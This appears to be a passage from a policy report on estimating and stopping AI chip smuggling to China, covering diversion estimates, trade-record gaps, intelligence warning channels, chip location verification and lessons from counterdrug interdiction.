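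The size of an order can also differ greatly from the number of chips delivered. Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston businessman who pleaded guilty in 2025, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Epoch counted only the 1,776 that the plea deal indicates reached China.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar totals. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 to produce one for 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 percent ranges where they exist. Epoch supplied the ranges for the CNAS and Zakaria estimates.

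| Source | Period | Estimate | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2023) | 2023 | Hundreds, possibly low thousands | Chips | Judgement from early reports |
| Epoch AI, earlier view | 2024 | Tens of thousands | Chips | Brief judgement in a wider essay |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | Chips | Vendors multiplied by sales, plus cloud companies |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | Chips | Diversion cases and resale market |
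| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | Chips | Projection from the CNAS estimate |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | Chips | Diversion cases and resale market |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | H100 equivalents | Diversion cases and resale market |
| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | More than $1 billion | Dollars | Investigation of the resale market |

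The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's resale calculation uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in 2024, and Zakaria's estimate also builds on the CNAS figure. If The Wall Street Journal's count of vendors was misleading, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Epoch's estimate from its list of diversion cases is the main independent check, but it depends on the detection rate, which is uncertain.

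Epoch changed how the model treats vendors' sales. Grunewald and Fist drew one average sales figure for all vendors in each simulation, so in an extreme run 150 vendors could each sell 12,000 chips a year, or 1.8 million in total. Epoch let sales vary between vendors and also allowed for good and bad years across the market. High sales by some vendors then partly offset low sales by others, which makes extreme totals less likely.

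### Why chips, dollars and computing power differ

Epoch and CNAS disagree about both how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and which ones. Epoch's median estimate is 24 percent higher than CNAS's in number of chips, but 54 percent higher in computing power. Epoch assumed that about 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly older A100s, whereas CNAS put the H100 and H200 share at about 67 percent.

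ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers convert a chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's. In Epoch's figures, an A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100 and a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. A smuggler who switched from 10,000 H100s to 5,000 B200s would smuggle half as many chips but supply 25 percent more computing power.

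A chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how much useful work it does, so peak speed is an incomplete measure too. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for CNAS was that smuggled chips supplied 10 percent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models and 6 percent of what it acquired for running them. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power equals roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. These figures don't establish that the smuggled share rose, because the CNAS estimate covers one year's acquisitions and Epoch's covers everything accumulated by the end of 2025.

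The number of chips a dollar figure represents depends on the chip model and the seller. Black-market servers with eight H200s cost about $330,000, according to Tom's Hardware, 50 percent more than Nvidia's price for China. At the black-market price, $1 billion would buy about 24,000 H200s. Servers with newer B300 chips have reached about $1 million, according to Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown*. If each holds eight chips, $1 billion would buy 8,000 B300s. Indictments usually give the manufacturer's price, while reporters in China often hear the resale price, which Epoch says can be up to twice as high.

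### The residual method

Analysts can estimate diversion from one country by adding up the chips that entered it and subtracting those they can account for:

**Unexplained chips = imports − installed chips − lawful re-exports − stock**

Stock includes spares, chips in warehouses and servers not yet switched on. The number of installed chips is usually the hardest to find. If analysts know how much electricity the country's AI data centres use, they can estimate the number by dividing that figure by the power needed per chip, including a share for cooling and other equipment.

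Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips and its known data centres draw 120 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that power could run 85,714 chips, which leaves 14,286 unaccounted for. The table also shows how this number changes if 5,000 chips are in storage and companies have lawfully re-exported another 4,000.

| Power per chip | Chips installed | Missing before other deductions | Missing after stock and re-exports |
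|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kW | 92,308 | 7,692 | −1,308 |
| 1.4 kW | 85,714 | 14,286 | 5,286 |
| 1.5 kW | 80,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors in either can change it greatly. Changing the power per chip by about 7 percent can almost halve the number of chips missing before other deductions. The negative number in the table means the country appears to have more chips than it imported, so at least one input must be wrong.

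Chips draw less power when idle, so an analyst who assumes that they are always busy will underestimate how many are installed and make honest operators look like smugglers. Data centres may also run ordinary servers or older chips on the same power supply. Attributing all the electricity to the newly imported chips would overestimate how many are installed and hide some diversion.

Inspectors can count servers instead, but smugglers have found ways to deceive them. Allen describes smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines before an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then sent the chips on. Even an accurate inspection may therefore not show where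 the chips are a month later.

### Megaspeed's unexplained chips

The best-known public use of this method concerns one company, Megaspeed, rather than a country. The count for Megaspeed's imports up to November 2025 was 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwell chips. According to Crypto News Navigator, this count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data company Big Trade Data. Epoch quotes Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the import count.

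Nvidia denied any diversion, citing several inspections of the data centres, and said that all the chips were accounted for, according to Thairath Online. Bloomberg also found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Huang had acknowledged to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, and that the company said in its defence that it had not known. His admission does not show how many of those chips were Megaspeed's.

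Part of the gap could have causes other than smuggling. Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's inspections or stayed in storage. According to Senator Cotton's letter, US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The customs figure may also be too high. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded it as an import.

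Overlooking one site would also have a large effect on the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant suspected of smuggling* reports that Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, took back 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Megaspeed in Malaysia and gave it to another customer. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for about 49,000 chips. An analyst who missed one site of that size could find a false gap almost as large as the one Bloomberg found. The true number might be lower because Blackwell chips draw more power than H100s, and at 1.8 kilowatts per chip the site could run 38,000.

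Chips may still have been diverted through Megaspeed, but because of these possibilities, Epoch's estimate of the number ranges from zero to 50,000. An investigator could narrow that range by matching the serial numbers on import invoices with those in the data centres, and by checking that each server was switched on and contained the chips.

### What would narrow the estimates

Satellite images mainly help analysts estimate how many chips are installed. The images can set an upper limit for each site, but analysts cannot easily tell how much of a building is empty or which chips are inside. This makes satellite images less useful in China, where a large data centre may contain no smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but the site uses Huawei's own chips.

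Electricity records are more informative because they show how much power a site uses rather than how much it could use. Analysts could also measure the consumption of a data centre whose chips they had already counted, to calibrate their estimate for other sites. If this narrowed the range in the invented example to 1.38 to 1.42 kilowatts per chip, the number of chips missing before other deductions would be about 13,000 to 15,500, instead of 7,700 to 20,000.

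Black-market prices show whether chips are becoming scarcer. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. The price of a B300 server in China then roughly doubled between late 2025 and the months after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, according to Particle.news. The increase suggests the prosecution disrupted supply, though uncertainty about lawful H200 exports may also have pushed prices up.

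Using prices to estimate how many chips still get through requires an assumption about demand. If each 1 percent rise in price cut purchases by 1 percent, a doubling of the price would mean that sales had halved. If buyers were half as sensitive to price, sales would have fallen by only 29 percent. Both figures would be wrong if demand had grown in the meantime, as it often does for AI chips.

Tax records can confirm that particular servers reached Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* cites invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, supplied a subsidiary in Shenzhen with 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers for $92 million. The invoices do not identify the chips or the original source. An agency with wider access to such records could measure the volume that reaches buyers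 through formal sales, though it would miss cash deals and false invoices.

Intercepted orders could help estimate the detection rate, which causes most of the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate. Suppose prosecutors and journalists have publicly identified 20 smuggling networks, and an intelligence agency, using its own sources, has identified 30, ten of which are also on the public list. The public list then contains a third of the networks the agency found. If it also contains a third of all networks, there are about 60 in total. If only five networks were on both lists, the estimate would rise to 120.

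Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the two lists are independent and that every network is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups would probably notice large networks first, so the lists would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low. If prosecutors had learned of some networks from the agency, analysts would have to remove those names from one list. They would also need to estimate the numbers of small and large networks separately, because a few large ones may carry most of the chips.

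### Estimates for individual countries

Neither CNAS nor Epoch broke down its total by country, so their figures cannot be used to rank the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. Trade statistics provide some clues, but most measure all trade in servers rather than diversion.

| Place | Public figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $3.8 billion of imports recorded by China and $0.6 billion of exports recorded by Malaysia, 2024–25 | Two records of the server trade from Malaysia to China |
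| Singapore | 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, 2024 | Sales billed to customers there |
| Taiwan | $1.87 billion or $2.40 billion of exports to Malaysia, March 2025 | All computer systems |
| Thailand | $1.5 billion of imports, 2023 | All servers |
| Hong Kong | $5.7 billion of imports, 2023 | All servers |
| Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, 2023–25 | Restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China |

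The evidence of diversion is strongest for Malaysia. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records and found that China recorded about $3.2 billion more in servers imported from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exporting to China. A smuggler has a reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since China has generally allowed the trade in restricted chips. Epoch described the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but not proof of it. Chinese officials may record Malaysia as the origin of servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips.

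Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some buyers were probably building data centres, and others may have been rushing to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. A sharp rise in imports is therefore a good reason to look for diversion, but it can't be used to measure how many chips were diverted.

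Even basic trade totals can be inconsistent. For Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, TrendForce gives $2.40 billion and Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion, although both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration. They may have used different product categories or versions of the data. The gap of about $530 million nearly equals the total server exports to China that Malaysia recorded over two years.

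Seizures confirm that smugglers use a route, but not what share of smuggled chips travels along it. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The exporter had declared them as computer components bound for another Asian country. A rise in seizures might mean that smuggling has increased, or only that officers are searching more cargo, a problem that also affects estimates of cocaine flows.

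The figures for Thailand and Hong Kong come from the OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, which uses a customs category for servers as a rough proxy for AI hardware. The category covers many machines without advanced chips, and the data end in 2023, before smuggling appears to have reached a large scale. The figures might help an analyst establish a normal level of trade, but they are almost no use for estimating recent diversion.

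Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore is poor evidence of diversion because it is based on billing addresses. Grunewald and Fist treated the 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue attributed to Singapore as exports to the country, and inferred that many of the chips were going to China. But according to Nvidia's annual report, the figure reflected where customers were billed, and less than 2 percent of its revenue came from products shipped to Singapore. An American company, for example, could pay through a Singapore office for servers shipped directly to a data centre in Texas. Grunewald and Fist did not use the 18 percent figure as an input to their model.

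Some diverted servers physically pass through Singapore. According to Fortune (2025), servers in a fraud case that Singapore's prosecutors valued at $390 million went on from Singapore to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. If one analyst counted these servers as diverted through Singapore and another counted them as diverted through Malaysia, adding the two counts would double the total. Both counts would be wrong if the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

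Longer routes make double counting worse. All Eyes on Wagner traced chips from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a company in Vietnam, and then to a related company in Suzhou, China. If one such shipment were worth $1 million, the Singapore invoice, Taiwan's export record, Vietnam's import and export records and China's import record would add up to $5 million. Analysts can avoid this by including only chips that arrive in China in the total, and listing the countries on each route separately. When deciding where to post export control officers, the most useful country to identify is the one where the chips left their declared route, because an inspection there could still have stopped them.

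## Warning exporters, banks and officials in time to stop a shipment

A warning about a shipment loses most of its value once the goods pass the last person who can stop them, whereas an estimate of diversion is still useful a year late. The time available varies. The Malaysian shell company that fooled Nvidia's inspectors kept its chips for some weeks before they left for China. In the southern Texas case, agents needed only three days to seize the pallets after a logistics firm told them where to look.

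No agency has published how long it takes to turn a secret report into a hold on a chip shipment, so the steps below are inferences from general rules on handling intelligence.

### From a secret report to a held shipment

In the invented example from earlier, a Hong Kong broker writes that forty pallets will leave New Jersey on Friday, described as "adapters". Suppose the NSA intercepts the message on Monday. An analyst has to translate it and recognise that the adapters may be servers. The analyst is more likely to recognise this if BIS has told the agency what false descriptions smugglers use.

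If the message names the American warehouse company, the NSA would normally replace the name with a phrase such as "a US company", because the privacy rules for intelligence reports protect companies as well as citizens. BIS would have to request the name and justify the request. The name is the most useful fact in this message because it identifies the building agents need to visit.

The agency also has to sanitise the report, often by writing a short version called a "tearline". A tearline that gives only the month the servers will leave, without the day or the number of pallets, protects the source better, but BIS then has to search a month of shipments instead of one day's.

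Lawyers and the agency that collected the message then decide what BIS may do with it. They might let BIS officials read the tearline but not repeat it to the freight company. If reporting, naming, sanitising and approval each take a working day, BIS cannot act before Friday morning, when the truck may already be loaded.

Agencies could save time by doing some of these steps together and agreeing on wording in advance. For example, they could let BIS ask any freight firm, without giving a reason, to hold a shipment for inspection. Officials on loan from the NSA, as Chung proposes, could also request the company's name on the first day.

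BIS can then look for the pallets in electronic export filings. Exporters must submit these before the goods leave, and BIS and customs officers can see them (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). For air cargo, the usual deadline is two hours before departure. A search on Wednesday might find nothing because the shipper has not filed yet, so officials would need an automatic alert for any filing that names the broker.

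These filings come closer to real-time warning than any other shipping record that US officials routinely receive, but the exporter chooses how to describe the goods. They also cover only exports from the United States, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia does not appear in them.

### Who can hold the goods

| Channel | Who can act on it | How quickly it can work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
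| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | Immediately | Other suppliers can still sell to the buyer |
| Private warning | An exporter or freight firm | Within hours, once officials approve it | Someone at the firm may tell the buyer |
| Published red flags | Any exporter | Only when a matching order arrives | Smugglers can read them too |
| Entity List addition | Every exporter | Usually weeks or longer | A smuggler can register a new company |
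| BIS–FinCEN alert | Banks | Up to 30 days for a bank's report, or longer if it has no suspect | Banks see payments more clearly than cargo |
| Customs hold | Officers at the port | Within hours | The goods must still be in port |
| Message to a foreign government | Its customs officers or police | Depends on local law and willingness | Officials there may not act |

An "is informed" letter is the strongest way to stop a named seller. BIS can give the notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days, so an official could stop a sale with a phone call.

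A private warning leaves the seller to decide whether to ship. In guidance from July 2024, BIS described several kinds of warning, including "red flag" letters, which tell a company that a particular customer may have diverted goods. Ignoring a letter is risky because, under the "knowledge" standard, a red flag obliges the seller to ask further questions, and a seller that received a letter would find it hard to claim later that it had no reason for suspicion.

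Published red flags reach far more companies but contain less information about any one buyer. BIS has issued some for data centres and cloud providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Avellar and Grunewald's examples are an order that does not match the buyer's stated needs and a configuration that would not suit the declared location. A salesperson could notice either without secret information.

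The Entity List is a poor tool for stopping a shipment already under way and is better suited to preventing later orders. An interagency committee normally votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal, and BIS then has to publish the addition. Even then, BIS rules usually let goods already on their way to the listed party continue for a limited time.

Once chips are abroad, American officials mostly depend on the host government to stop them. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to give at least 30 days' notice before sending advanced American AI chips out of the country. This gives Malaysian officers a legal reason to stop an undeclared shipment, but they need to know which shipments to inspect. Even when officials are warned, they may not act, as the email to a Malaysian official in the Earthmade case suggests.

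### What FinCEN's alerts achieved

The best public data on any of these channels come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' suspicious activity reports. In June 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert asking banks to look for Russian evasion of export controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, it listed 22 red flags and described what banks might see, such as end-use certificates, export documents and payment messages that name other parties. FinCEN's *Supplemental Alert* of May 2023 added nine customs codes for high-priority goods.

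FinCEN published its analysis of the response to the alerts on 8 September 2023, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Analysis Reveals Patterns and Trends in Suspected Evasion* (2023). Between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, banks and other financial firms filed 333 reports that cited the alerts, or about six a week. The reports described almost $1 billion of suspicious activity, according to FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*.

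A bank can notice signs of diversion in payments without seeing the cargo. For example, an American maker of parts for fluid systems received payments from Russia until October 2022. That month, a company in Central Asia began paying for purchases instead. The change suggested that Russian customers had found an intermediary, but the new payments continued until January 2023, so some of the goods may have left before anyone reported the pattern.

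FinCEN says the reports led to new investigations, strengthened existing ones and resulted in "detentions and seizures of unauthorized exports". It does not say how many shipments officials stopped. The 333 reports are not a count of stopped shipments, because one report may cover many shipments or none.

The dollar total is also a poor measure of success because it includes attempted transactions, unpaid payments, amended reports and repeated reports on the same activity. Some of the transactions date from 2016, six years before the alerts. In October 2026, FinCEN similarly cautioned about a different alert that totals from bank reports can include lawful activity and do not verify crimes, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026).

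The figures also don't measure the alerts' effect, since banks might have filed some of the reports anyway. In one of FinCEN's examples, an American underwater technology company returned money to a Russian centre between April and June 2022. The refund may mean that a sale fell through, but nearly all of that period came before the first alert.

BIS could measure how well the alerts work by recording when each bank became suspicious, when the goods left, whether officials held the shipment and what they found inside. No comparable analysis of AI chips appears to be public, although FinCEN and BIS later extended their request to cover export control evasion worldwide.

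Suspicious activity reports may arrive too late to stop a shipment, because a bank normally has 30 days to file one after it first detects suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. But the bank must also telephone law enforcement if a violation needs immediate attention. The reports are confidential, so BIS cannot simply tell an exporter that a customer's bank has filed one.

FinCEN can give banks more specific information in meetings. In September 2026 it brought global banks together to discuss Iran's finances and procurement networks, according to Newsroom America. At a similar meeting on AI chips, FinCEN could tell banks which payment patterns to check before they release a customer's money.

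### How a chip can show where it is

A chip can also be a source of alerts if a trusted "landmark" server times its replies to check its location. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip:

**Maximum distance in km = 100 × (round-trip time − minimum processing time), with times in milliseconds**

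Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and receives a response after 9 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to prepare it. The chip must be within 800 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A 25-millisecond response would not prove that the chip was in China, because network congestion could also have caused the delay. The server would have to repeat the query and use the fastest response.

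Tang and Tran reported that early versions were precise to within a few hundred miles, which corresponds to several milliseconds of uncertainty. Smugglers can exploit this by placing a relay at the approved site and connecting it by fibre to a chip elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of uncertainty lets smugglers add about 100 kilometres of fibre without being detected. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package so that its replies don't pass through the operator's computers. In their simulations, this reduced the variation in response times from chips at the approved site to 2.6 milliseconds and exposed every relay to a chip 300 kilometres away. However, the simulated network carried no other traffic, and the design would not help with chips already sold.

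Repeating the test makes false alarms rarer. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that an honest chip would fail about one test in a thousand. They flag a chip only if it fails at least nine of its last thousand tests. If the failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one in a million chance of being flagged in any given thousand tests. A network fault could break that assumption by making every chip in a data centre fail together.

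Avellar and Grunewald describe location checks as "near-real-time", but this applies only once a chip is running and connected. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to a check, so the method would not have located the New Jersey pallets. If buyers had to connect their chips by a deadline, a missed deadline could still serve as a warning. A one-week deadline might have exposed the Malaysian shell company before its chips left.

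Another of their proposals would also work on chips that are still in their boxes. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation. BIS would first need a registry of owners, and embassy staff would need to be able to recognise copied serial numbers.

Location checks would be cheap compared with chipmakers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends a central system that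 lets one organisation know where each chip should be, even after several resales, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

### Nvidia's programme and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

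The operator controls the software and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove it. Requiring some customers to run it may help, because a customer whose chips stop reporting would have to explain why. Nvidia did not say in the announcement how soon it would notice if chips stopped reporting, or whether it would tell BIS.

Nvidia also created a global intelligence team of people with government experience to work with the intelligence community. The team could become a point of contact for sanitised warnings, but it is too new to have published results.

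The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, on 26 March 2026, though some websites wrongly say that Congress passed it that month. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The negotiated bill was not yet law and was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

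Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, alerts might not follow soon. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could also accept alternatives to signal timing, including the periodic audits and company certifications listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). These would reveal a missing chip only at the next audit or certification. Rehman adds that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

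The original bill would also require companies to report diversion or tampering, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). In response to fears of a "kill switch", the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill would not require a way to switch off a stolen chip. Officials who received an alert would still have to find the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The industry's commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Transformer's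 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia fears losing the trust of overseas customers, who could buy from other suppliers.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose exporters send 10,000 shipments in a year and smugglers divert 200 of them. A test that catches 80 percent of diverted shipments finds 160. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800 shipments, it produces 490 false alarms. Only 160 of the 650 alerts, or about 25 percent, identify diverted shipments.

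Now suppose intelligence about brokers and routes first narrows the search to 1,000 shipments, of which 150 are diverted. The same test finds 120 of those 150 and wrongly flags about 43 of the other 850.

| Shipments tested | Diverted shipments among them | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Diverted shipments missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 650 | 160 | 25% | 40 |
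| 1,000 chosen with intelligence | 150 | About 163 | 120 | 74% | 80 |
| The same 1,000, with 10% false alarms | 150 | 205 | 120 | 59% | 80 |

Using intelligence to narrow the search cuts the number of alerts by three quarters. If each alert takes two days to investigate, the work falls from 1,300 staff days to about 325, which frees a lot of time for investigators who already have too many cases. However, 40 more diverted shipments get through, mostly because the intelligence did not identify them.

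The last row of the table accounts for a likely overlap between the intelligence and the test. The companies that intelligence picks out tend to be new and to ship through Malaysia, so a test that looks for the same features will wrongly flag more of the honest ones. The test helps most when it uses different information, such as a serial number or the weight of the cargo.

The strength of evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. Holding a shipment is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm from delaying an honest customer. When 25 percent of alerts are right, there are about three false alarms for each correct one, so a diverted shipment has to do at least three times as much harm as a mistaken hold. When 74 percent are right, a diverted shipment need only do about a third as much harm as a mistaken hold. A phone call to check the buyer's address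 takes so little effort that it may be justified on much weaker evidence.

### When a fast warning does harm

A warning can expose its source. If only three people knew that a broker's shipment of chips would leave on Friday, and customs officers open that shipment and no others, the broker may work out that someone talked or that a message was intercepted. Officers could disguise their interest by inspecting several similar shipments, but this delays honest exporters. If a source is likely to reveal much larger shipments later, an agency might reasonably let one small shipment go.

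Warnings can also reach the smugglers. If BIS had sent a warning about the Southeast Asian buyer to Super Micro's sales staff, one of the alleged conspirators inside the company might have seen it. It would be safer to contact a company's lawyers or compliance staff, who in this case had put shipments on hold, and to ask them not to tell the customer.

Like a mistaken link in a secret network map, a private warning can harm an innocent customer. An exporter who receives one and fears prosecution has a strong reason to drop a small customer rather than investigate. That customer may have no way to appeal, whereas a company on the Entity List can ask the government to remove it.

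BIS could reduce this harm by telling the exporter how confident it is and promising to withdraw the warning if the suspicion proves wrong. It could also ask the exporter to get specific evidence from the buyer before shipping the next order, such as a photograph of the installed servers with their serial numbers. A smuggler would have to fake this evidence, but an honest buyer could provide it within days.

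## What counterdrug intelligence achieved

The United States has used secret intelligence to stop cocaine at sea for more than three decades. Its unusually detailed records show how agencies have fared when they learned of a shipment abroad and had to find it before it arrived.

### How Joint Interagency Task Force South works

Joint Interagency Task Force South (JIATF-South) is a Defense Department organisation in Key West, Florida, that tracks drug shipments leaving South America. In *Joint Interagency Task Force–South*, a study for the National Defense University, Munsing and Lamb (2011) counted four military services, nine agencies and eleven partner nations among the task force's contributors. The CIA, the NSA and the NGA work there alongside the FBI, the Coast Guard and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A rear admiral at the task force told Diálogo Américas, for its article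 *Inside JIATF South a Team of Teams Combating Illicit Trafficking*, that JIATF-South had 22 liaison officers from 20 countries, who explain what their governments can contribute and how best to use their intelligence.

An operation often starts with a tip from a DEA informant that a boat is about to leave. The task force has small teams of intelligence officers in US embassies who pass such tips to Key West. Analysts there compare them with intercepted messages, imagery and radar, then send a patrol aircraft to find the boat and a ship to meet it. This process, called cueing, spares crews from searching the ocean at random.

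US law bars the military from making arrests, so the task force hands control of the ship to the Coast Guard before anyone boards the suspect boat. A Navy ship also replaces its flag with the Coast Guard's. If the boat is registered abroad, the Coast Guard asks that country for permission to search it. The State and Justice Departments then agree with the other government on who will prosecute.

Prosecutions also produce new intelligence. In 1998 José Castrillón Henao, who had organised shipments for Colombian traffickers, agreed to cooperate with US officials to avoid more time in jail. He could reportedly pick out the smuggling ships from a list. Officials built a task force around him, called Panama Express, which offered arrested smugglers lighter sentences if they became informants. By one count, its intelligence led to the disruption of 600 tonnes of cocaine and more than 1,300 successful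 prosecutions in about a decade. However, a former director of the task force said that traffickers killed many of the informants.

Munsing and Lamb credit better intelligence for much of the task force's results. In 2003 the task force could rely on 20 aircraft and 12 ships a day. By 2009 it could expect about eight of each, yet it seized over 30 percent more cocaine. Intelligence was probably not the only cause. GAO's *Drug Control* (2005) also listed armed helicopters and more help from transit countries among the reasons for an earlier rise in seizures.

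The improvement took years, and a joint cell for chips could start just as slowly. Agencies were slow to send staff at first (the Customs Service filled only eight of its 22 posts), and the Defense Department halved its contribution. For several years the task force disrupted less cocaine than its predecessor had in 1992. Partners grew more willing to help once they saw that the task force let them take credit for seizures and quickly turned secret reports into versions that foreign officers could use.

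### How many shipments it stopped

GAO's *Drug Control* (2019) followed known smuggling events at sea through each stage of an operation. The last column shows the share of all known events that ended in a seizure or disruption.

| Fiscal year | Known events | Pursued with ships or aircraft | Found | Seized or disrupted | Share of known events stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,397 | 383 | 171 | 135 | 9.7% |
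| 2015 | 2,218 | 526 | 246 | 192 | 8.7% |
| 2016 | 4,575 | 1,186 | 451 | 322 | 7.0% |
| 2017 | 4,251 | 1,071 | 410 | 309 | 7.3% |
| 2018 | 3,854 | 793 | 357 | 245 | 6.4% |

In 2018 the task force pursued about one in five of the shipments it knew of and found fewer than half of those. Its main performance measure that year was still 69 percent, because it covers only what happens after crews have found a boat. The measure is a fair way to judge the crews, but it is of little use for estimating how much cocaine gets through.

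Better intelligence can also make the overall rate look worse. Between 2014 and 2016, the number of known events more than tripled, perhaps partly because analysts changed how they classified them. Seizures and disruptions more than doubled, but the share of known events stopped fell. If BIS received many more leads on chips without more agents to follow them, it could likewise stop more shipments but a smaller share of those it knew about.

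General John Kelly, then head of US Southern Command, told senators in March 2014 that a shortage of ships and aircraft kept his forces from pursuing 74 percent of suspected maritime trafficking. *Budget Shortfalls Reversing Southcom Gains, Commander Says* (Roulo, 2014) quotes him as saying, "I simply sit and watch it go by." GAO's figures support his estimate, implying that 73 percent of known events went unpursued in fiscal 2014 and 79 percent in 2018.

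Kelly's explanation is plausible but harder to check, because GAO does not give a reason for each event that the task force did not pursue. Officials may also have confirmed some events only after the boat had landed. In 2014 the task force stopped 35 percent of the shipments it pursued. At that rate, even with enough ships to pursue all 1,397 known shipments, it would have stopped only about 490, and probably fewer, since it presumably chose the most promising targets first.

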